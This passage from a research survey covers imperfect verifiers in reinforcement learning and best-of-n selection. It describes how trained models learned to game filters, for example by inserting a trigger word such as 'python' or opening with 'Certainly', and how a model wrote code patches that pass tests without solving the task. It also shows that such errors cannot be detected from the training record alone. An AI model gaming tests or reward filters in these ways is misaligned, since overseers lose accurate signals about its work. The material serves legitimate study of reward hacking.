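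"Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage, but it was rarer. Few right answers contained it, so rewarding right answers made the phrase less common before it could spread. Rare phrases with a positive advantage still spread, because the model learned them along with the right answers. These are tendencies over 51 runs, and not all phrases near the middle of the range fit them closely.

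How reliably the trigger gets an answer accepted also matters. When the filter accepted answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models stopped using the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect filter. The retraining model predicts this direction, since right answers still passed every time and so were more likely to be accepted.

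If a trigger always gets an answer accepted, right answers and triggered ones keep their original ratio in the retraining model. Reinforcement learning can do worse because it can favour whichever kind of accepted answer is already more common. In the model of Rad and colleagues, the most common kind of right answer eventually replaces all the others. A wrong answer that always passes earns the same reward as a right one, so it could replace the others in the same way. This would help explain why the starting frequency matters so much.

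A trigger that the model never produces has no effect. Egashira and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that had already learned to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, and its accuracy rose as if the filter had been perfect.

Removing some of a filter's errors can make the outcome worse. A filter that accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, accepted strictly fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides. Yet the models trained with the one-sided filter ended up less accurate, especially OLMo, probably because it taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

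### Why the training record cannot reveal the misses

As in the retraining model, a rising acceptance rate can hide a fall in the share of right answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when this happens, assuming that the filter accepts every right answer. If *s* is the acceptance rate and *q* the accepted error share, the share of right answers is *s*(1 − *q*), which falls whenever *q* rises enough to outweigh the gain in *s*. For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the accepted error share rises from 10% to 30%, the share of right answers drops from 45% to 42%.

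They also identify two forces that change *q* during training. The first pushes the model toward accepted wrong answers in proportion to their share of all accepted answers. The second comes from overlap between skills. A change that makes right answers more likely than rejected ones may make accepted wrong answers even more likely, or it may make them less likely. If it makes them less likely by enough, *q* falls.

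A more complete record of training would not help. If the filter gives the same verdicts when every accepted answer is right as when a tenth of them are wrong, the model trains in the same way and the records are identical, so any alarm based on the record must go off equally often in both cases. Moya and colleagues prove this for every possible monitor, including one with access to all the model's parameters and every verdict. Detecting the errors requires some information about correctness that does not come from the filter.

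### A rising score and falling quality

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, November 2026) described an experiment in which a program could compute the true quality of every output. The task was to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. Each case had ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, with only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program could check them all to identify exactly which features had determined a decision.

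An explanation's true score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (whether the explanation cites enough features to settle the decision). If three features matter and an explanation cites those three and five others, its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/8, so its true score is about 0.55.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on various flawed versions of this score. One, the "sufficiency" score, measured whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model trained on it learned to cite more and more features. By the end, the flawed score had reached 0.940, while true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs trained on the true score reached 0.838 and 0.905.

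Before training, the researchers measured how often each flawed score ranked the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error.

| Score used in training | Wrong rankings before training | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Each feature misread 5% of the time | 4% | 0.82 |
| Recall only | 13% | 0.69 |
| Each feature misread 15% of the time | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
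| Sufficiency | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Each feature misread 30% of the time | 31% | 0.64 |
| Allow/block decision only | 50% | 0.71 |

Scores that made few ranking errors did little harm, even when they were far from the true values. For example, a score based on outdated rules rated explanations much too low but still ranked them nearly correctly, and the models trained on it did about as well as those trained on the true score. The training method compares attempts at the same problem, so a constant error in the score cancels out.

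The last row of the table shows a different problem. Nearly every explanation named the right decision, so nearly every attempt got full marks, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Random errors did far more harm here than in the arithmetic experiment. With ten features and a 15% chance of misreading each one, the filter makes at least one mistake on 80% of explanations, so the same 15% error rate can mean very different things in different studies. However, the random errors did not make the model cite more and more features. For a given rate of wrong rankings, scores that were too generous did about 2.3 times as much damage as scores that were too harsh.

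### What failed to replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program in different software and repeated the experiment with two models and several settings. The sufficiency score did damage in all ten new runs, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven. The model also cited more features than before in every run.

The size of the damage did not replicate. It was 0.218 in the original experiment and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. "Damage" means the gap between a model trained on the flawed score and one trained on the true score, so it can be positive even if both models improved. The new runs support the claim that this flaw makes training worse, but give much weaker support to the claim that it leaves a model worse than it was before training.

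The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including the number of parameters they trained, the numerical precision and the length of training, but none accounted for it. As predicted, a weak starting model, Phi-3.5-mini, showed damage of only 0.017, which rose to 0.087 when they gave the model more preparation. A model may have to be fairly competent before it can exploit a flaw.

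Generous scores again did more harm, with a ratio of 3.2, but the uncertainty interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. On 14 real sets of access rules, the researchers found no damage distinguishable from zero. Those tasks were so easy that the model learned little even from the true score.

### The same tests against a stronger model

Researchers had planted the flaws in both of these experiments. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for flaws in the existing tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. He asked a language model to write patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the problem. He then ran each passing patch alongside the official fix and counted it only if the two behaved differently on some input.

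When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, the tests accepted such a patch on 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). When the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote them, the same tests did so on an average of 57.8% of tasks over three runs. A rate measured with one model can therefore be far too low for its successor.

For these figures, both models could see part of the official fix, which a model in training normally can't. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see it, its rate fell to 32.0%. A patch can also differ from the official fix and still be acceptable. If only differences on inputs described in the task count, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

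Rajan also examined patches that had already been used as training data. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model, had fine-tuned it on 5,016 records of agents at work, each ending in a patch that passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the official fixes, leaving out any that matched a fix exactly. Of the 873, 19.4% gave a different result from the official fix on a case described in the task. A language model judged 6.9% to be wrong, and the figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how he combined the verdicts of two models. No person checked these verdicts. In a second training set, R2E-Gym, the share judged wrong was 5.4%.

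### Why 57.8% and 6.9% measure different things

The 57.8% is a share of tasks, and the 6.9% is a share of accepted outputs. A task counts toward the 57.8% if even one wrong patch passes, however rare such patches normally are. The 6.9% also depends on how often the generator makes such patches.

Suppose there are 100 tasks with ten accepted patches each, and the tests let through one wrong patch on each of 58 tasks and none on the other 42. Then the tests accept a wrong patch on 58% of tasks, but only 58 of the 1,000 accepted patches, or 5.8%, are wrong.

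The share of tasks on which a wrong patch gets through also grows with the number of attempts. Sonnet 5.5 got one through on 28 or 29 tasks in each run, but on 35 different tasks over the three runs. A random generator's accepted error share does not grow this way. The two figures also come from generators with different aims. Sonnet 5.5 was trying to pass without solving the problem, while the agents behind the training data were trying to solve it.

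Rajan measured both shares on another benchmark, DeepSWE. A model looking for weaknesses got a wrong patch through on 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%). A series of model reviews confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models were wrong (0.9%). Both figures are minimums because the reviews were strict and the attacks were brief.

For a learning generator, the share of tasks indicates how much the share of outputs could grow, but not whether training will make it grow.

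### A leaky test suite that did almost no harm

Zhang (2026) tested this directly in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* by training a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python exercises from MBPP. In one condition, the filter was the exercises' original tests, about three per exercise, and in the other it was a separate set of about 105 per exercise. Everything else was the same, and each condition had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang registered the main comparison in advance, including the rule that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points would count as benign.

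During training, the original tests gave rewards 8.37 points higher than the larger test sets did. On new exercises scored with larger test sets, the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points. The 90% interval ran from 0.42 points in favour of the original tests to 0.74 points against them.

The model also did not learn to produce more of the programs that only the weak tests accepted. These made up 14.5% of accepted programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. About half were wrong, and the rest failed the larger test set for other reasons, such as faulty tests. Two other model families also showed no increase in this share over 800 steps, although the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in one of them.

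The wrong programs had little in common that a model could learn. On the exercise with the most wrong programs, all 55 confirmed ones were different. They were ordinary mistakes, and the untrained models already made most of the same kinds. The tests were selecting from errors that existed before training, as they would with a random generator. An ordinary mistake that passes the tests for one exercise usually won't help with the next, whereas a word like "python" in the arithmetic experiment works on every problem.

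The reward still sometimes favored faulty programs. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, all the passing programs failed the larger test set, so they received all the reward. This caused no measurable change over 400 steps.

The result is reassuring only for small models and short training. Training improved scores on new exercises by about two or three points in both conditions, so there was little improvement for weak tests to undo. The data are consistent with a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of the gain.

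On longer tasks, better tests do seem to help. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, checked 17,861 software tasks and found that the tests for 30% of them accepted a plausible wrong patch. They strengthened many of these tests and trained a 4-billion-parameter model in matched comparisons. Stronger tests lowered the model's apparent success in training but improved its results on new tasks. Liu and colleagues strengthened tests they already knew to be weak, whereas only 77 of Zhang's 250 exercises had a known weakness before training. That, the larger model and the longer tasks could explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

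### Which errors can a generator exploit?

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect filters and concluded that most of the apparent contradictions come from mixing different kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning. Wrong acceptances that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the model can't trigger have a limited effect or gradually reduce accuracy. The review puts the leaky Python tests in this last group.

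The best-known evidence that random errors do little harm comes from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), who trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP and reversed the filter's verdicts on every attempt at some of the problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a loss of less than 2 points when up to 15% of these groups of attempts were reversed. In the revised paper, the average loss is under 1 point with up to 20% of groups reversed and about 2 points with 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these losses, and at 20% it includes a loss of 2.9 points.

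The model still learns when fewer than half the groups are reversed, because the average score keeps the right sign. Reversing a whole group turns every score in it into its negative. If this happens with probability *p*, the average score is (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* times what it should be. At 30%, the model still gets 40% of the correct signal, and at 50% the average is zero. Plesner and colleagues found that errors on individual attempts did more harm, with a 10% error rate lowering the model's best score by 3 to 5 points. They drew new errors each time the model met a problem, which they say does not represent a filter with permanent blind spots.

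Even random errors can severely harm some models. Gupta and Joshi report that in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen model lost only about 4 points on a set of math problems when the filter reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, while a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%.

Permanent errors can do damage even when the model has no trigger to learn. In *Noisy data is destructive to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered performance by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Plesner and colleagues, whose findings the title seems to contradict, studied reversed verdicts that change each time. Those errors tend to cancel out, whereas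 a wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time the problem comes up.

The survey also repeats an outdated figure from the first version of Rajan's paper, that a known wrong patch passes the tests on 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Rajan later found that on three of the 14 tasks behind that figure, the supposedly wrong patches were the official fix. Removing those tasks gives the 22.4% above.

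Whether a model can exploit an error explains most of these results, but it is hard to predict. One model may be able to exploit an error that another can't, as with the "python" trigger. A stronger model or a longer run might exploit a blind spot that a small model can't use in 400 steps, so the leaky-test result doesn't show that those tests would be safe with either.

The evidence also comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ended in September 2026, found no training studies of filters for long tasks done by agents. The experiment by Liu and colleagues appeared a month later.

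## Is this Goodhart's law, and when is it the extremal kind?

Goodhart's law covers several different failures, and filtering can cause any of them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant described in 2018. Each involves a goal and a proxy, which is easier to measure and usually correlates with the goal. For a filter, the goal is a proposal's true quality and the proxy is the proposal's score or verdict.

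A basketball coach who picks players by height could run into all four:

- The regressional form comes from an imperfect correlation. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best, because other things matter too.
- The extremal form appears when the proxy gets so high that the usual relationship breaks down. The tallest man on record stood 2.72 metres and needed leg braces to walk.
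- The causal form comes from changing the proxy without changing the goal. Thick soles make a team taller but no better at basketball.
- The adversarial form comes from other people exploiting the proxy for their own ends. College players exaggerate their height to attract scouts.

If only the regressional form applies, the tallest candidate is still the coach's best choice on average. In the extremal case, the coach would do better to pick someone shorter.

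Garrabrant illustrates the extremal form with random points. Each point's proxy and goal values are correlated and normally distributed, but no point can lie outside a circle around zero. If you draw *k* points and take the one with the highest proxy value, increasing *k* at first raises both of its values. When *k* is large enough, you end up at the point on the edge of the circle where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is zero.

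The table works this out for a correlation of 0.8 and a circle with a radius of three standard deviations.

| Highest proxy value | Draws it takes, roughly | Average goal value there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 85 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | 1,800 | 1.3 |
| 2.9 | 1 million | 0.6 |
| 3 (the edge) | No limit | 0 |

### More draws, a higher mark or a learning generator

Drawing more proposals against a fixed pass mark does not make the accepted outputs more extreme, because the mix of accepted outputs does not depend on the number of proposals. This holds for the company that redraws models until one passes its alignment test, provided its ideas succeed or fail independently. The company still faces the regressional form of Goodhart's law, since a model that passes has only a 50% chance of being aligned. If the pass mark is so high that the test is unreliable there, the company has an extremal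 problem from the first draw, and more draws do not make it worse.

Raising the pass mark makes the accepted outputs more extreme. So does best-of-*n*, which draws *n* proposals and keeps the one with the highest score. It has no pass mark, but the winner has to beat *n* − 1 others, which works like a pass mark that rises with *n*. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) points out that a larger *n* draws candidates from the tail of the generator's distribution, where a reward model makes more errors.

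A generator that learns a filter's blind spots is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. The original description involves an agent with its own goal, but training can have the same effect without any intention, as when models learned to write "python" and invent a result. Training can also produce the causal form, as when starting an answer with "Certainly" changed the verdict without changing the arithmetic. Because the 1/*s* limit on enrichment does not hold across rounds of training, a learning generator can come to produce outputs that it almost never made before. If nobody has tested the filter on such outputs, the problem is also extremal.

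*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) was an early attempt to apply these four forms to reward models. In its example of the causal form, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for a high score then gives longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, the adversarial form was unlikely to appear because the models were too weak for such strategies, and the results might not hold for stronger ones. In the more recent arithmetic experiments, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters exploited a planted flaw.

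### How far can best-of-n move the output?

Let *u* be the share of the generator's proposals that score lower than a given one. For a single random draw, all values of *u* between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The chance that all *n* draws fall below *u* is *u*ⁿ, so the winner's *u* has the density

*n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹.

This is never more than *n*, in line with the earlier limit that no output becomes more than *n* times as common. Almost all of the increase is at the top of the range of scores. With 64 draws, 47% of winners come from the top 1% of scores.

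Researchers often summarise the whole shift in one number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times more common each output has become, and average this over the selected outputs. For best-of-*n*, this is the average of log(*n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹), or log *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of log *u*. The average of log *u* for the winner is −1/*n*, which gives

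divergence = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With natural logarithms, that is 1.4 for 10 draws and 5.9 for 1,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. If a generator has just two equally likely outputs, best-of-*n* can at most double the share of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is close to exact when the generator is unlikely to produce the same output twice in *n* draws, as with long texts.

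A fixed filter has its own limit, log(1/*s*), which does not depend on the number of proposals, *n*. In the running example, this limit is 0.43.

A small divergence does not guarantee a good result. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study training that rewards a high score and penalises divergence from the original model. A model can raise its average score by about *c* points if a share *c*/*t* of its outputs score above some very high value *t*. If extreme scores are not too rare in the original model, this adds very little divergence when *t* is large, and the outputs need not be any better. Best-of-*n* can't do this as easily because it multiplies the share of those outputs by at most *n*. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-*n* avoids the severe form of this failure for a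 broad class of score distributions that excludes power laws.

### How a stricter journal can publish worse papers

A higher pass mark can lower average quality even if nobody learns or cheats. Lagziel and Lehrer (2019), in *A Bias of Screening*, give the example of a journal that receives papers of four true grades: 10% are A−, 40% are B+, 40% are B− and 10% are C+. Referees give the correct grade 80% of the time. Otherwise they are two steps too high or two steps too low, with equal chances. If the journal receives 1,000 papers, the top referee grades go to these:

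| Referees' grade | Papers that are truly A− | Papers that are truly B+ |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 10 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 40 |
| A− | 80 | 0 |

If the editor publishes everything graded A− or higher, 90 of the 130 published papers (69%) are truly A−. If the editor raises the bar to A, only 10 of the 50 published papers (20%) are. No paper in the pool deserves an A, so every A is a mistake, and most mistakes of that size come from the much larger group of B+ papers. The editor would do best to publish the papers graded A+ and A− and reject those graded A.

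The referees in this example are unbiased, since they are too generous as often as they are too harsh. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that for any bounded range of quality, some unbiased error makes a higher bar do worse than a lower one, and can even make it no better than accepting everything. Their proof uses rare but large errors. Nearly all assessments are then exact, so a bar just below the highest true quality works almost perfectly. A bar above the highest true quality lets through only proposals with a large positive error, which good and bad proposals are equally likely to have.

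This can't happen if a higher assessment is always evidence of higher quality. Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality meet this condition, but the journal's errors don't. The problem also requires a high bar, so filters that remove only the worst proposals avoid it, as long as the errors are limited in size.

### Why the tail of the error matters

Best-of-*n* has the same weakness when large errors are common enough. Suppose half the proposals have quality 1 and half have quality 0, and the filter's score is the quality plus a random error. A good proposal needs an error of 9 to score 10, and a bad one needs an error of 10. The share of good proposals at that score depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9.

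The table compares three standard error distributions. Normal errors have light tails, so large errors are extremely rare. Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom has heavy tails, and the Laplace distribution is on the border between the two.

| Score | Good, with normal errors | Good, with Laplace errors | Good, with Student's *t* errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
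| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

A normal error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than one of 9, so a proposal with a score of 10 is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, each extra point makes an error 2.7 times rarer, so a score above 1 is no stronger evidence of quality than a score of 1. With the heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is hardly rarer than one of 99, so a proposal with a score of 100 is little more likely to be good than one picked at random, and less likely than one with a score of 2.

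Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that when quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it, the effect of increasing *n* in best-of-*n* depends on the error distribution. Quality approaches its maximum with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and falls back to the average of an unselected proposal with heavy-tailed errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

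Kwa and colleagues tested the effect with simulated data. Each score was the sum of a goal and an independent error. They took the highest-scoring of *N* draws, for *N* from 1 to 65,536, and repeated this 100 times for each setting. The goal's standard deviation was twice the error's (except for one error distribution with infinite variance), so the score and the goal had a correlation of about 0.89 across ordinary draws, high enough that anyone who checked a random sample would have thought the score excellent.

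With normal errors, the goal kept rising with *N*. In five of the six combinations tried with moderately heavy-tailed errors, the goal rose at first and began to fall somewhere around 100 to 1,000 draws. In the sixth, it kept rising until about the largest *N* tested. Errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no finite average, made selection useless from the start.

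Kwa and colleagues prove matching results for a rising pass mark, assuming the error is independent of quality. If the error has heavy enough tails compared with quality, the average quality of what passes returns to the average of all proposals, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error has light tails and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of what passes grows without limit.

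### When bad proposals have more variable scores

Selection can fail even when errors have light tails, if the size of the error depends on quality. In *Whether or Where?*, best-of-*n* did worse than random selection when errors were normal but had a larger spread for bad proposals. The very highest scores go to the proposals the filter scores least consistently, even if their average score is low.

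Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-*n* as a race between the top-scoring right answer and the top-scoring wrong one. If both kinds have normally distributed scores, the highest of *n* scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log *n*) standard deviations. A higher mean decides the race when *n* is small, but a larger standard deviation decides it when *n* is large. If right answers have the higher mean and wrong ones the larger standard deviation, the wrong ones catch up at about

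*n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, their top scores catch up with those of right answers after about 7 draws. At 1.3 it takes about 260 draws, and at 1.2 about 270,000. After that, accuracy falls toward zero, even though all the scores are normally distributed. The formula gives only a rough estimate of the number of draws at which accuracy peaks.

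When errors depend on quality, a lighter tail can be worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which large errors occur mostly in low-quality proposals. Selecting for a high score then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is thinner but still heavy. Predicting the result therefore requires knowing which proposals have the large errors, as well as the tail of the error.

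### Do real reward models have this problem?

The reward models that researchers have checked look fairly safe in this respect. Kwa and colleagues had a Llama model write 16,000 short responses and scored them with Starling 7B, an open reward model. The scores were roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found that optimising hard against small reward models lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because those models' errors depended on quality.

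Gui and colleagues tested for declines using public data with 32 responses per prompt on five kinds of task. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per math problem, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. When the researchers hid the question, one model's accuracy on the harder problem set peaked at best-of-4 and was 6 percentage points lower at best-of-256. The answers were the same in both conditions, so the decline came from the filter alone. These results cover at most a few hundred draws, and a decline could still start with more draws.

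### Why small trials can't predict large ones

A scoring filter has a different miss rate *p* and pass rate *r* at every pass mark. Its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all these pairs, with *p* on the horizontal axis and *r* on the vertical axis. The curve runs from the origin, where the mark is so strict that nothing passes, to the top right corner, where the mark is so lenient that everything passes. A filter that scores at random gives a straight diagonal line, and a better filter gives a curve that lies above it.

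As the mark rises, *r* and *p* both approach zero, and *r*/*p*, the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that a proposal is good, approaches the slope of the curve at the origin. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that best-of-*n* approaches the same limit as *n* grows. If the slope at the origin is *k*, the accuracy in the limit is

(1 − *b*)*k* / [(1 − *b*)*k* + *b*].

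If half of all proposals are good, a slope of 4 gives a limit of 80%, a slope of 1 gives 50% (no better than a random pick), and a slope of 0 gives 0%. If some good proposals score higher than every bad one, the limit is 100%.

With only two draws, the slope at the origin hardly matters, because the accuracy of best-of-two depends only on *b* and the area under the whole curve, which is the chance that a random good proposal scores higher than a random bad one. Two filters that perform equally well in a small trial can therefore perform very differently in a large one.

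For example, suppose half of all proposals are good. Filter A puts 80% of the good proposals and 20% of the bad ones in its top group, and ranks proposals at random within each group. Filter B does the same, except that it gives one in 1,000 bad proposals a higher score than all other proposals.

| Proposals drawn | Accuracy of the top pick, filter A | Accuracy of the top pick, filter B |
|---|---|---|
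| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 65% | 65% |
| 10 | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 80% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 0.5% |

The difference is too small to notice at ten draws, but at 10,000 filter B almost always picks a wrong answer. A system with a fixed pass mark, which takes the first proposal in the top group, would be right about 80% of the time with either filter. It would need two draws on average, the same number as best-of-two, which is right 65% of the time. Dorner and colleagues prove that a fixed mark is at least as accurate as best-of-*n* for the same average number of draws whenever the ROC curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right.

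Filter B's curve is not concave, because it stays at zero until the miss rate reaches 0.1% and then rises steeply. Dorner and colleagues show that best-of-*n* can get worse with more draws only if the curve has a non-concave stretch. They also prove that unless a filter is perfect in the limit, no small trial can determine its accuracy in the limit. For any number of draws and any margin of error, there is another filter that matches its accuracy within that margin up to that number and then falls to 0%, and another that does the same but then rises to 100%. If we know the curve is concave, we can rule out a decline, but not a later rise to 100%.

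Poor results in a small trial can also mislead. If wrong answers score higher on average but their scores vary less, accuracy falls at first and later recovers as the number of proposals grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pattern "reward grokking".

Dorner and colleagues used two language models, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-32B, as filters to score a smaller model's answers to grade-school math problems. The two filters gave the same accuracy with few draws per problem, but clearly different accuracy with more.

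Iyengar reaches the same limit for filters that sort proposals into score bins. As *n* grows, the accuracy of the top pick approaches the share of right answers in the highest bin. This can be higher or lower than the accuracy of a random pick among accepted answers, which is the share of right answers among all of them. In Iyengar's test on one set of math problems, the answer with the highest score from Weaver, a system that combines several weaker verifiers, was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single call to a judge.

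A trial can reveal a blind spot only if it is large enough to include proposals that fall in it. Gui and colleagues prove that changing which proposals get the top share *δ* of scores changes best-of-*n* accuracy by at most *nδ*. Filter B's blind spot covers 0.05% of all proposals, so at ten draws it can lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point. In the paper's simulations, best-of-*n* was still improving steadily at 512 draws under one heavy-tailed error distribution (Student's *t* with 30 degrees of freedom), although the theory guarantees an eventual decline. Gui and colleagues conclude that no set of labelled proposals, however large, can show that best-of-*n* keeps improving once *n* exceeds the size of that set.

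## What do attempt limits, submission costs and extra checks achieve?

An attempt limit caps the total risk. The chance that at least one bad proposal gets through after *n* proposals is never more than *nbp*, so dividing the acceptable risk by *bp* gives a safe number of proposals. In the running example, *bp* is 1.77%, and a target of 5% allows 5/1.77 = 2.8 proposals, so the limit is two. A target of 1% doesn't allow even one proposal without a better generator or filter. Allowing 100 proposals at a total risk of 5% requires a *bp* of 0.05%, which, with the same generator, means cutting the miss rate from 5.9% to 0.17%.

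The calculation requires current values of *b* and *p*. If the generator learns, a limit based on their starting values can be far too high.

Limiting attempts doesn't change the share of a random generator's accepted outputs that are bad. A company that splits 1,000 proposals into 500 tasks with two proposals each still accepts about 17.7 bad ones, or 2.7% of its accepted outputs. A system that stops at its first acceptance has at most a 2.7% risk of accepting a bad output on each task, so it meets the 5% target without any limit. Limits do lower the share of bad outputs when tasks differ in difficulty, because late attempts go mostly to the hard tasks. They also give a learning generator fewer verdicts to learn from.

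### When the filter knows the number of attempts

A filter can also raise its standard to allow for the number of attempts. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) studies a researcher who wants a regulator to approve a treatment. In the simplest version, the researcher tests the treatment *k* times and shows the regulator only the best result. Each result is the true effect plus a random error.

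Suppose the regulator's pass mark gives a useless treatment a 5% chance of approval after one test. If the researcher secretly runs ten tests and submits the best, that chance rises to 40%. A regulator who knows about the ten tests can raise the mark until the chance is 5% again. The distribution of the errors determines whether this leaves the regulator better or worse off than a single test would. The table shows the results for a good treatment whose true effect is two points larger than a useless one's.

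| Distribution of errors | Good treatments approved, one test | Good treatments approved, best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64% | 97% |
| Gumbel | 32% | 32% |
| Exponential | 37% | 32% |

The best of ten normal errors varies less than a single error (a standard deviation of 0.59 instead of 1), so the best result is a more precise measurement once the regulator has allowed for the upward shift. With exponential errors, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.24, so picking the best result makes the measurement less precise. With errors from the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values, the spread stays the same. The best of *k* Gumbel errors behaves like a single error plus log *k*, so the regulator can cancel the effect by raising the mark by log *k*.

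With Gumbel errors, the extra tests are a waste for the researcher because they don't improve the chance of approval. But a researcher who ran only one test when the regulator expected ten would do worse.

The regulator rarely knows *k* exactly. Di Tillio and colleagues show that uncertainty about *k* always hurts the regulator when the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. When the errors are normal and one or two tests are equally likely, the regulator often still does better than with a single test, unless it was inclined to approve from the start. These results apply to repeated tests of one proposal, while the best-of-*n* results apply when the researcher picks the best of several different proposals.

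### Making attempts expensive

An imperfect filter attracts bad proposals when attempts are cheap. According to *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016), a regulator can deter companies that know their drug is bad by setting the miss rate equal to the cost of a trial divided by the company's benefit from approval. If a trial costs 15% of what approval is worth, a company with a bad drug loses money on average whenever the miss rate is below 15%. Tetenov estimates that 15% is about right for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually precedes approval.

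The same rule is much stricter for software. If an attempt costs ten cents and an acceptance is worth $100, bad attempts lose money on average only when the miss rate is below 0.1%.

Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, extend the rule to studies that test several hypotheses at once, such as a drug's effect in different groups of patients. Every extra test gives a useless drug another chance of approval, so the miss rate for each of *n* tests should be

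cost of the whole study / (*n* × benefit of one approval).

If the study costs the same however many hypotheses it tests, the allowed miss rate for each test shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of hypotheses. This is the Bonferroni correction, which divides a fixed total risk equally among the tests. If the cost grows in proportion to *n*, no correction is necessary, because the researcher pays in full for each extra chance.

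For drug trials, Viviano and colleagues calculate significance thresholds that fall between no correction and the Bonferroni correction. If 5% is right for one test, the threshold should be 3.2% for two tests, 2.6% for three and 1.4% for a very large number. Bonferroni gives 2.5% for two tests and 1.7% for three, and tends to zero as the number of tests grows. In a separate data set of program evaluations, doubling the number of treatments raised costs by only about 11%, so the right correction was close to Bonferroni. The model assumes that researchers announce every test in advance and report all the results.

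### Banning rejected applicants for a round

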